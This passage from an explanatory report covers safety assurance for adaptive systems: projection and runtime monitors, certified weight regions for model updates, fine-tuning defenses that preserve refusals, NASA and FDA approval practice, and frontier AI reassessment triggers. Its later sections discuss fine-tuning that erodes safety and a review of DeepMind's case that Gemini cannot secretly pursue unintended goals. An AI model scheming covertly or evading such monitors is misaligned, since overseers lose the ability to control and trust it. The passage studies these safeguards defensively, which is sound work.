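| Normalization | 0 and 5.1 | Gain grows without limit |

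Both the table and the proofs ignore the actuator lags. Annaswamy and Fradkov call robustness to unmodeled dynamics considerably harder than robustness to bounded disturbances, and note that many of the results they cite for it use projection. Designers often combine repairs, as NASA did with leakage and gain limits in its adaptive rocket controller.

Machine learning has similar methods for all four. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) pairs leakage with the penalty on large weights known as ridge or $\ell_2$ regularization, the dead zone with early stopping, projection with projected gradient descent, and normalization with step-size rules such as Adam. The formulas are nearly the same, but they usually serve different purposes. Developers typically penalize large weights to avoid overfitting, and the penalty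 pulls the weights towards zero, where a language model has no useful behavior. Someone trying to preserve a safety assessment would instead pull them towards the weights that passed it.

### A wall in the wrong place

Tsakalis simulated what happens when the projection set is bounded but not safe throughout. The correct setting of the controller's two parameters was $(1, -1)$, and projection confined them to a box, with the first between 0.3 and 3 and the second between −4 and 4. For 85 time units the reference signal was weak, and a small disturbance pushed the parameters towards $(1, 4)$, a point inside the box at which the loop is unstable. When the disturbance stopped and the reference jumped to 1, there was a burst in the output, and this happened again in each cycle. Doubling the size of the box doubles the worst-case burst.

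A dead zone made the bursts much smaller, but the tracking error came close to 2 with a reference of 1. The best results came from shrinking the box during operation to exclude parameter values that past measurements had ruled out. The first burst still happened because the early data gave little information about which values were dangerous, but the data from that burst were enough to prevent large ones later. The method needs a reliable bound on the noise, and the guarantee applies only if the plant doesn't change.

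For most safety purposes, the engineer needs either a set of parameter values that are all known to be safe before adaptation starts or a way to intervene when the parameters go wrong, because learning which values are dangerous from the first accident isn't good enough.

### Simplex: a verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, takes the second route. It is the best-known form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a system while it operates. An untrusted controller, which may be adaptive, runs the plant most of the time. When the plant gets too close to a safety boundary, the monitor switches control to a simpler, already verified controller.

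Most of the work lies in deciding when to switch. Take the same plant, and suppose that the actuator can push with a force of at most 5 and the disturbance never exceeds 1. Let the verified controller command $u = -3x$, cut off at ±5. If $x$ is positive and the actuator pushes back at full strength, then in the worst case

$$\dot x = x - 5 + 1,$$

which is negative only if $x < 4$. The verified controller can therefore recover from any error below 4, and it eventually brings the error down to 0.5 or less. Beyond 4 no controller can promise to recover, because the actuator isn't strong enough.

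The monitor can't wait until the error reaches 4, because the adaptive controller may do anything between two checks. At worst it pushes the wrong way at full strength, so that $\dot x = x + 6$. If the monitor checks every $h$ seconds, it has to switch as soon as the error exceeds

$$10e^{-h} - 6.$$

With checks every 0.1 seconds, the adaptive controller can run up to an error of 3.05. That threshold falls to 1.41 with checks every 0.3 seconds and to 0.07 with checks every 0.5 seconds, at which point the adaptive controller would hardly run at all.

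This proof makes no assumption about how the adaptive controller learns, so learning cannot invalidate it. The guarantee can still expire for other reasons. If the disturbance can reach 2, the recoverable range shrinks to 3 and the old switching rule is wrong. Sensor errors and actuator lags shrink the range further.

The idea carries over to AI agents when software can check an action before it takes effect. For example, a limit on payments still holds however the agent's weights have changed. The idea works less well for harmful advice. A classifier can serve as the monitor and a refusal as the backup, but nobody can calculate which conversations are still recoverable, and fine-tuning may have made the classifier less likely to flag harmful content.

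### A region of weights in which every model passes

Projection needs a set that is safe at every point. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate such sets for neural networks. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $P$ the distribution of data for the original task, and $\phi$ a score for which lower is better, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A locally invariant domain is a connected region $T$ of weight space that contains $\theta$ and satisfies

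$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Every model in the region meets the requirement on average. A developer can then train on anything, by any method, and replace the result with the nearest point in $T$:

$$\Pi_T(\theta + u) = \arg\min_{\theta' \in T}\|\theta' - (\theta + u)\|,$$

where $u$ is the proposed update. The guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has written. It promises nothing about the new task. The region containing only $\theta$ itself also satisfies the definition, and it forbids all learning.

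Large regions are the useful ones, but finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. Projection then means clipping each weight to its interval. To certify a box, they pass intervals through the network layer by layer instead of single numbers. They count an example as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer. An optimizer then widens the box as far as the requirement on $\phi$ allows.

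Worst cases add up quickly in this calculation. Suppose one output of a single layer depends on 1,000 inputs, each of size 1, and each weight may move by 0.01. In the worst case the output moves by 10, whereas changes of that size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.3. With several layers, the calculation also combines the worst cases from every layer, even when no single set of weights produces them all.

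When a model learns several tasks in a row, the method calculates a box $T_i$ after each one and restricts later updates to the intersection:

$$T^* = T_1 \cap T_2 \cap \dots \cap T_i.$$

If the first task allows a weight between 0.2 and 0.9 and the second allows it between 0.5 and 1.4, later training has to keep it between 0.5 and 0.9. The overlap always contains the current weights, but it can only shrink with each task, so the model gradually loses room to learn. Developers who keep some old data can calculate new ranges around the current weights and may regain some of that room.

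### What a finite sample can certify

Nobody can calculate the average over $P$ exactly, so the certificate relies on a sample. For a score between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the condition

$$\hat\phi_N \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{(b-a)^2\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\hat\phi_N$ is the average over $N$ samples and $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. At 95% confidence, 1,000 samples cost 3.9 percentage points of error rate and 10,000 cost 1.2. Chebyshev's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also offer, needs only a finite variance but can cost up to 7.1 points with 1,000 samples.

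A single set of examples can certify the whole box because each example is scored by its worst case over the box. But those examples must not have influenced the choice of box. The paper's text calls for held-out data, while its pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the model and to find the box. Also, because the method saves several boxes and later picks whichever suits the new task, all their certificates must hold at once. With ten boxes and 1,000 examples, a standard correction for this raises the margin for sampling error from 3.9 points to 5.1. A regulator would want both problems fixed, and neither is hard to fix.

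### Results, and how much of each model they cover

| Test | Network | Part that the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | The whole network |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | ResNet18, about 11 million weights | The classifier on top |
| Hate-speech classification | Five embedding models, including M2-BERT with 80 million weights | One linear layer |
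| Multilingual sentiment | Commercial and open embedding models | One linear layer |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split the ten MNIST digits into five tasks and averaged results over 100 runs. When the network was given the task each image came from, it learned new digits and retained the old ones, as did networks trained with standard methods. In the hardest setting, where the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with other methods there, and with 15,000 stored samples it beat A-GEM, an established method that also replays old data.

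On CIFAR-10, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives when the network had to sort each new pair of classes into animals and non-animals. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy that uncertified methods actually achieved, as expected for a worst-case bound.

In the language tests, frozen embedding models turned each text into a list of numbers, which a linear layer classified. For hate speech, the researchers trained this layer on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, certified a box of parameter values for accuracy on that dataset, and then updated the layer on five others. For sentiment, they started with English and moved to other languages. Both tests gave useful lower bounds on accuracy for the original task. Accuracy on the new hate-speech data sometimes fell slightly, and sentiment accuracy was about as good as with an uncertified method.

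How much the model can still learn depends heavily on the shape of the box. In a two-task MNIST test, the plain method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to 39%. When some data from the second task was available in advance to shape the box, accuracy reached 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. The optimizer kept widening the limits on weights that hardly mattered, so the biggest box wasn't the best one. If developers can't anticipate the next update, they may get a sound guarantee but a model that barely learns.

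The computing cost is modest at this scale. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with certification and 16 without.

### Constraints without a proof

Fine-tuning methods for large language models also restrict updates, but without certifying the result. Peng and colleagues propose one called CWAC, which constrains weights and activations together. On the weight side, they run harmful prompts through the original model and collect the inputs $X$ that reach a given layer. They then allow only updates for which

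$$\Delta W\,X \approx 0,$$

so that the layer would respond to those inputs as before. On the activation side, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find features linked to refusals. A penalty during training discourages those features from changing on harmful prompts.

They compared CWAC with ordinary fine-tuning and five other defenses on sentiment, news and math data. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, followed by task accuracy, both in percent.

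| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safest other defense | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5 / 85.0 | 18.9 / 78.1 (AsFT) | 10.8 / 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 / 87.2 | 17.6 / 73.8 (AsFT) | 9.8 / 87.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 / 85.8 | 33.7 / 74.3 (AsFT) | 24.2 / 85.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 / 90.7 | 19.7 / 84.0 (SPPFT) | 10.1 / 91.6 |

AsFT keeps updates within a narrow region around directions associated with alignment, and SPPFT protects the layers that matter most for safety. Both made the models much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but less accurate. CWAC seems to avoid the loss of accuracy, and it had the lowest share of unsafe responses in 10 of the 12 model-task combinations.

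On a medical question set, Mistral scored 90.7% with CWAC and 64.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. A constraint can help by preventing overfitting, but a gap of 26 points suggests that the ordinary training was poorly tuned. Even with CWAC, 31% of responses were unsafe when half the training data was harmful, and 68% were unsafe at a high learning rate in a separate test.

The equation $\Delta W\,X \approx 0$ is not a guarantee, because it holds only for the inputs recorded before training, and these can shift as earlier layers change. The activation penalty discourages such shifts but doesn't rule them out. These methods are still worth using, since a drop from 66% to 10% is large, but the tuned model still needs to be tested.

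### How far the certificates reach

The certified results cover far fewer adjustable weights than the networks contain. The largest OpenAI embedding model in the study produces 3,072 numbers per text, so a linear layer that sorts texts into two classes has about 6,000 weights. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the embedding model itself. Fine-tuning a frontier language model can change billions of weights across dozens of layers.

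Faster computers alone won't close this gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, which can effectively freeze the early layers. Their calculation also assumes activation functions that only rise, but many language models use functions that dip before rising. Attention, in which a model multiplies activations by one another, makes intervals widen even faster. Tighter methods may help, but we still seem far from certifying a usefully large box for a whole frontier model.

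A more realistic near-term use is a small safety classifier on top of a frozen model. Its developer could retrain it on a new kind of harmful request and guarantee that it still catches a stated share of the old kinds. Compliance would be easy to check, because software only has to confirm that every weight is inside its interval. This works when the developer controls deployment, but someone who has downloaded an open model can retrain it without keeping the weights inside their intervals.

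Even a perfect certificate of this kind would guarantee only an average over a fixed distribution. If it guaranteed safe responses to at least 95% of 10,000 test prompts, the model could still fail on any 500 of them, including every prompt about explosives, and an attacker would ask only about those. Average accuracy is a sensible requirement for recognizing digits, where one mistake is about as bad as another, but some failures on harmful requests can do far more harm than others.

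The framework allows separate limits for separate groups of prompts, which would help, but each group would need many samples. Using Hoeffding's inequality to certify a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 1.5 million samples per group, even if none of them fails. The rule for clean trials needs only 3,000 because it uses the fact that no failures were seen. But here a trial is clean only if no model in the box fails on that prompt, which is much harder to achieve than one model passing.

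Someone also has to turn each requirement into a score that the interval calculation can handle. This is simple for a yes-or-no classifier but harder for a chatbot, where the score might depend on a judge, usually another large network, that evaluates the whole reply. The guarantee doesn't cover requirements that nobody has written down, such as a limit on sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

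## How aviation and medicine approve systems that adapt

A limit on what a system can learn helps a regulator only if it fits into an approval process, and most of these processes assume that a product won't change after approval. Civil aviation has largely kept that assumption. US medical regulators have relaxed it by letting manufacturers make certain changes under a plan agreed in advance. NASA, which approves its own rockets, has launched one with an adaptive controller.

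### Why adaptive software fits aviation rules badly

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, traces the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to one idea behind civil aviation certification, that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behavior before anyone uses it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects developers of flight-critical software to follow a standard called DO-178 or to justify another method. Under DO-178B, the version in force in 2008, developers define their tests before writing any code, state in advance what counts as a pass, and explain why their chosen test points are enough.

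Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reviewed 25 items that the standard requires and judged six of them harder to supply for adaptive software: the requirements, the performance targets, the verification plan, the test cases, and two sets of documents that depend on these. Other items, such as source code and quality records, are no harder to supply.

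The controller from the drift example shows why. It commands $u = -kx$, so an error of 0.1 should produce a command of −0.5 when the gain is 5 and −1.2 when it is 12. Either command can be correct, depending on what the controller has learned. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, points out that the parameters can take infinitely many values, even within a limited range. A tester can't try them all, and may not know what output to expect because the system's exact state depends on its past learning.

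Airliners already use a partial form of adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate sets of control gains for different speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and the flight computer selects the set that matches the current conditions. This fits the rules because engineers can test each set under the conditions it was designed for. It doesn't help with a damaged wing, because nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

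Jacklin didn't expect stability proofs to be enough for approval. A Lyapunov proof needs a model of the aircraft, which may be wrong after damage, and it doesn't establish whether the controller will learn fast enough to prevent a crash. Few certification officials can follow such proofs, so Jacklin expected much of the evidence to come from detailed simulation. But certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion, and by the rule for clean trials, showing that would take about three billion runs without a failure.

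Adaptation also causes a problem for backup computers. DO-178B favors redundant systems that calculate the same answer in different ways, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Two adaptive controllers could reach the same final state by different routes and disagree until they get there, even though neither is faulty.

Wilkinson and colleagues proposed doing much of the work earlier. Engineers would first build a safety case for the whole system, then derive requirements from it, and then verify the software. The requirements would limit each learned parameter to a range that engineers can verify, state when adaptation may start, and specify what happens if a parameter leaves its range. This resembles projection with a backup controller. The study is not FAA policy, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the necessary analysis tools did not exist.

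In January 2018, Nguyen reported in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that no adaptive flight control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace. The newer standard, DO-178C, didn't address such software either. More recent work on machine learning in aviation has mostly started with models that stop learning before they fly. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats these models separately from software that keeps learning in operation, and the European regulator's 2024 concept paper on machine learning excludes software that keeps learning.

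### Rushby's proposal: argue for safety and check the assumptions in flight

A standard such as DO-178B specifies the evidence a developer must produce but leaves the argument from that evidence to safety mostly implicit. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, proposed making the argument explicit. In its simplest form,

$$A_1, \dots, A_n, S \vdash C,$$

which means that if assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, system $S$ satisfies safety claim $C$. The certifier then examines the argument and asks separately whether each assumption is believable.

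This means engineers no longer need to specify the correct value of every weight in a neural network, only to show that the hazards the network could create are under control. In the best case for a controller that adapts throughout the flight, the aircraft is safe for any values the controller might learn, so learning affects performance but not safety.

Other adaptive controllers would take over only when the normal one can't control the aircraft, for instance after serious damage. A certifier might accept more risk from such a controller, because the aircraft could otherwise be lost. The decision to switch then becomes the main concern. Rushby cites American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in 1997. Its software reset the pilots' flight displays because it classed the indicated roll rate, more than 40 degrees per second, as implausible. The reading was correct, and the pilots lost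 their instruments while trying to recover from a violent upset.

For the switch, Rushby suggests a monitor that checks the safety case's assumptions during flight. Checking each component against its own requirements is less useful, because every component may meet them while the aircraft is in trouble. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines lost power although there was still fuel on board. Both fuel computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer couldn't send its outputs. Further backups stayed off because the computers didn't report that both had failed.

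Rushby's risk formula shows how good the monitor has to be. Suppose a fraction $f$ of flights need the adaptive mode, failing to switch on such a flight costs $c_1$, and switching needlessly costs $c_2$. If $P$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could trigger a needless switch, the formula bounds the risk from needless switching by

$$(1-f)\,c_2\,P.$$

The adaptive mode can prevent at most $f c_1$ of expected harm per flight. If one flight in a million needs it and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the bound guarantees that the mode does more good than harm only when $P$ is below about one in a million. If a needless switch is only a hundredth as harmful, the limit rises to one in ten thousand. Making needless switches less harmful can therefore be as valuable as improving the monitor.

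The approach depends on finding all the assumptions. Rushby used automated proof tools on a pair of computers that check each other's outputs. The tools kept producing counterexamples until the model contained three assumptions. One was that if both computers receive the same input, that input is correct. This assumption is easy to overlook, and it fails if a faulty distributor sends both computers the same wrong number. The tools can't determine whether an assumption is true, and Rushby considered a flawed safety case the most likely cause of a flawed monitor.

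Safety cases also have to be maintained as systems change. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many safety engineers had no methodical way to work out how a change affects the safety argument. In an adaptive system, some changes happen in flight. In slides titled *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby concluded that since part of an adaptive system's design happens during operation, part of the safety argument should be made then too.

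### How NASA's rocket controller adapts

NASA's Space Launch System has a conventional controller with scheduled gains. An added part, Adaptive Augmenting Control, multiplies that controller's commands by a gain $k$, with a separate gain for each axis. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) lists three aims for the adaptation: it should do little when the conventional controller works well, respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its expected motion, and respond less strongly when the commands contain rapid oscillations.

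Such oscillations can come from fuel sloshing in the tanks, from bending of the rocket's body, or from its actuators. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket failed because engineers had the frequency of one bending motion wrong. The controller and the bending reinforced each other until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the launch failures that a controller like NASA's might have prevented.

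They give a simplified form of the adaptive law:

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\dot k = K_e y_e - K_s y_s - (k-1).$$

The signal $y_e$ grows when the rocket departs from its reference model, and $y_s$ grows when the steering commands change rapidly. The last term, leakage, pulls the gain back to 1. If the first two terms on the right hold steady at 0.6 and 0.2, the gain settles at 1.4. Once both signals disappear, the extra 0.4 decays as $e^{-ct}$. Here, unlike in the drift example, leakage returns the system to a controller that engineers have already tested.

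NASA limited $k$ to between 0.5 and 2.0, so the adaptation can at most halve or double the gain, a change of about 6 dB either way ($20\log_{10}2 \approx 6$). The figure comes from a guideline that the control loops of rockets with non-adaptive controllers should remain stable under changes of that size. The limits therefore keep the adaptation within a range that conventional analysis already covers.

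But engineers require that margin because their model of the rocket may be wrong. Suppose a loop can tolerate at most a doubling of its gain. If the adaptation doubles the gain by mistake, no margin is left for errors in the model. VanZwieten and colleagues therefore describe setting the limits as deciding how much of the margin to allocate to adaptation. The conventional guideline also assumes a constant gain, and the Markus–Yamabe example showed why that assumption matters.

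### What each analysis could and couldn't show

NASA's usual tests were poorly suited to this design. One calculates stability margins, but it assumes a linear system, and an adaptive controller is nonlinear. The other, Monte Carlo simulation, runs many simulated flights with random variations in about 450 properties, such as engine thrust, wind and fuel slosh. NASA has to sample randomly because testing every combination of just two values per property would take about $3 \times 10^{135}$ runs. But the conventional controller handled the expected variations so well that there was almost nothing left for the adaptation to correct, and the simulations barely tested it.

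NASA's Engineering and Safety Center and the rocket program therefore spent two years on a wider assessment, from 2014 to 2016.

| Analysis | Main finding | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov proof | Raising the gain in response to error, together with leakage, drives the rocket towards stability | The part that lowers the gain, and the gain limits |
| Conventional analysis at several fixed gains | Some loss of margin on an undamaged rocket, as expected | Changes in the gain over time |
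| Circle criterion, a test for gains that vary | Whether the gain limits were reasonable for a rocket that matches its model | How the adaptation actually moves the gain |
| Margins measured in detailed simulation | About 5 dB more gain margin on average | Brief instabilities that the rocket could fly through |
| Monte Carlo runs with most variations doubled | Little effect on performance, except as the boosters burned out | Larger variations in bending and actuators |
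| 48 deliberately difficult cases | Recovery from several severe faults | Failures nobody had thought of |

The Lyapunov proof required changes to NASA's algorithm. In the original design, one error signal drove the adaptation and the gain multiplied a different one, but the proof works only if the two signals are the same. The analysts also squared the error in the adaptive law and moved the integral part of the controller. VanZwieten and colleagues (2023) say that the program adopted specific recommendations from the assessment so that the proof's conclusions would apply to those parts of the flight design.

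The proof still left out the part that reacts to rapid oscillations, whose design was inspired by the controllers of the X-15 and another early spaceplane project. The omission matters because this part is meant to handle sloshing, bending and actuator limits. Engineers studied it with describing functions, which approximate a nonlinear component's response to a sine wave. This method helps find oscillations, but it doesn't prove stability.

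The simulated margins are better evidence that the adaptation helps. Adding 5 dB to a 6 dB margin lets a loop that could tolerate twice its original gain tolerate about 3.5 times. The improvement fell to as little as 2.8 dB during the rocket's programmed test motions, because engineers had made the adaptation less sensitive then. The loop also lost about 5 degrees of phase margin, its tolerance for delay. The guideline for that margin is 30 degrees.

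The 48 difficult cases came closest to testing the adaptation's purpose, and were partly meant to find situations it could not handle. In one, the controller and a bending motion reinforced each other. Without adaptation, the steering actuators moved so much that the simulation counted them as lost. Adaptation lowered the controller's gain and kept the actuators working, though they exceeded their specified use near the end of the core stage's flight.

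### From a fighter jet to the Artemis flights

In 2013 NASA tested the rocket's control software on an F/A-18 that imitated the much heavier rocket's response in pitch. The software flew the jet through 95 rocket-like trajectories, in scenarios chosen to exercise the adaptation fully. In further tests, engineers deliberately made one of the jet's structural oscillations unstable, and the adaptation suppressed it. They also looked for harmful interactions between the adaptation and a pilot steering by hand.

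The jet flew an early version of the algorithm and couldn't reproduce a rocket's fuel slosh. NASA changed the adaptive law before the rocket's critical design review in 2015, and the gain then varied more in expected conditions. The assessment recommended rebalancing the design to reduce this. Engineers incorporated the recommendations and repeated the relevant analyses in 2016, then kept repeating key ones as the vehicle models changed. They had built the difficult cases into the standard simulation software, which made them much easier to rerun.

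The controller was active on Artemis I, the rocket's uncrewed first flight, from launch on November 16, 2022 until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the gain stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw for about 20 seconds as the boosters burned out. Engineers had expected the controller to respond then, because the two boosters don't lose thrust at exactly the same rate. The flight result was well within the range that simulations had predicted.

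The roll axis was more active than predicted during core-stage flight. Post-flight analysis attributed this to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel, and simulations that included the friction also showed more roll activity. Ground tests had already shown that the actuators did not meet their response specifications. NASA had analyzed the likely range of behavior and approved the deviation for the first flight only.

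Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptation does little harm on a healthy rocket, but weak evidence that it can rescue a faulty one, because the conventional controller needed little help. A gain change of 10% is less than 1 dB, out of the 6 dB available. NASA had also upgraded the rocket by the time Artemis II carried its crew around the far side of the Moon in April 2026 (NASA, 2026), so the gain measurements from Artemis I come from an earlier configuration.

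### Medical devices that change under an agreed plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with slower adaptation, as when a company sells software that warns hospital staff that a patient is becoming unstable, then wants to retrain it on data from more hospitals. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without submitting each one. The law requires the device to be safe and effective without any of these changes.

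The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts. The first lists the intended changes, which should be few and specific enough to test, such as retraining the model to improve its accuracy or extending it to data from a new scanner. The plan also states whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

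The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the pass mark for each change. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

Whether an update passes can depend on how the plan defines the pass mark. Suppose the plan requires the warning software to detect at least 90% of true emergencies, and a test contains 400 of them. An update that detects 364 has a measured rate of 91%, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 88%. This update passes if the 90% requirement applies to the measured rate and fails if it applies to the lower end. An update that detects 372 passes under either definition.

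In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device after each change with the device before any changes, and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This guards against a slow decline over many small updates. US law includes a similar precaution. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version of the existing one before any changes under that plan.

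A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new submission. For example, a plan for retraining the software to reduce false alarms wouldn't let the manufacturer claim that it can predict an emergency before the first signs appear. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too, which prevents a company from lowering the pass mark after an update fails.

A plan can still miss harm to a group if its tests don't score that group separately. Suppose 40 of the 400 emergencies involve children. An updated system could detect 12 fewer emergencies among children and 12 more among adults. The overall score would stay the same, but detection in children would fall by 30 percentage points. A separate pass mark for children would catch this.

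### What each approach fixes and what reopens approval

| | Scheduled-gain aircraft controller | NASA's adaptive rocket controller | Medical device with a change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before use | All the gains and the rule for choosing them | The conventional controller, the adaptive law and its limits | The intended use, the permitted changes and the tests |
| Free to vary | Which stored gains are in use | One gain for each axis | The model and, if listed, its inputs |
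| Check on a new setting | Tests before certification | Limits enforced by the software in flight | The manufacturer's tests before release |
| What reopens the assessment | A change to the design | A change to the algorithm or the rocket | A change outside the plan, or to the plan itself |

NASA's controller had to be acceptable at every gain it could reach, because nobody could test a new gain during a launch. This was feasible because the controller adjusts only one number for each axis. The FDA can allow changes to thousands or millions of weights because it approves the procedure for accepting a new model, and the manufacturer has time to apply that procedure before release. But the agency doesn't normally review each new version before patients encounter it, so it relies on the manufacturer to run the agreed tests honestly.

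Even when a change doesn't need a new submission, somebody has to decide whether the existing approval covers it. Aviation regulations divide modifications into minor and major, and the industry guideline that Wilkinson and colleagues describe calls for an initial analysis of how a proposed modification affects the original safety assessment. Under an FDA plan, the agency and the manufacturer make much of that decision in advance, when they agree on the list of changes. A vague entry such as "improve performance" would leave the decision open, because almost any retraining could fit it.

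Automatic updates narrow the difference between the two approaches. A medical device that retrained itself every night at each hospital could follow the guidance in principle, but its software would have to run the agreed tests and block any update that failed them, without waiting for a person. It would also need fresh, correctly labeled cases at every hospital. If each test uses 400 emergencies, a hospital that sees two a day would need 200 days to collect enough for a single test.

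## When assessments of frontier AI models must be redone

Under an FDA change plan, a manufacturer knows in advance which updates will require a new review. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have mostly written their own rules for when to redo an assessment. The European Union and California have recently added legal requirements.

A reassessment trigger is a stated event, date or measurement that requires someone to redo an assessment. Five kinds are in use: elapsed time, a change to the system, a capability threshold, measured drift, and an incident or new finding. All five depend partly on the developer's judgment, usually about what a word like "significant" means.

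### What a calendar covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, the company promises to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". Each report covers every model publicly available on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report.

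A model released the day after a coverage date could go seven months without being covered by a Risk Report, because the current report may take 30 days to appear and the next one another six months. In that time, the best models would become about five times as efficient at choosing AI experiments if their efficiency kept doubling every three months, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

Anthropic therefore also promises analyses between reports. It will publish one when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If Anthropic is slow to make that determination, the deadline is also delayed. Comparing a new model with those already analyzed is better than comparing it with the previous release, because small improvements can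 add up to a significant one. But a new model's system card can count as a public analysis, so the baseline may still change with every release.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Outsiders could check these numerical triggers more easily than whether a model was "significantly more capable", though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

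The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and a code of practice describes how to comply. Developers who sign the code agree to update the risk report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the safety framework the company maintains under this code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety framework at least once a year, but they could do this without retesting any models. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

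### Models covered by a test they never took

Google DeepMind has set alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) examines DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and questions how long such a conclusion can last. DeepMind argued that causing harm this way would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances. Its tests suggested that the model did not have enough of both.

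The reviewers' main worry about how long a safety case will hold is that developers want some of these abilities. A model that understands its situation is a better product, so DeepMind will be working to improve an ability whose absence makes the model safe. The reviewers ask developers to state how long a safety case remains valid and why, and what observed behavior would invalidate it.

This objection is strong, because the assumption about future models is a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. By the earlier margin calculation, if an ability doubles every three months, the alert threshold must be a factor of four below the critical level to cover a six-month interval. If it doubles every 14.6 months, a factor of 1.33 is enough. DeepMind's 2025 safety framework allows for more frequent tests if progress erodes the buffer, but someone has to notice the faster progress first. In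 2024, Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers confidently and that it had used rough predictions instead, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

The reviewers also couldn't tell what system the case described. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a later change falls outside the case.

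Their evidence against the requirement for stealth is more mixed. They cite two accidents to show that severe harm needs no special talent for deception. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to show that one change through a trusted channel can do severe damage.

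Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months, with little involvement from DeepMind. They could not determine whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. If it was only research, its expiry would not have affected any decision.

### Which changes make a new assessment necessary

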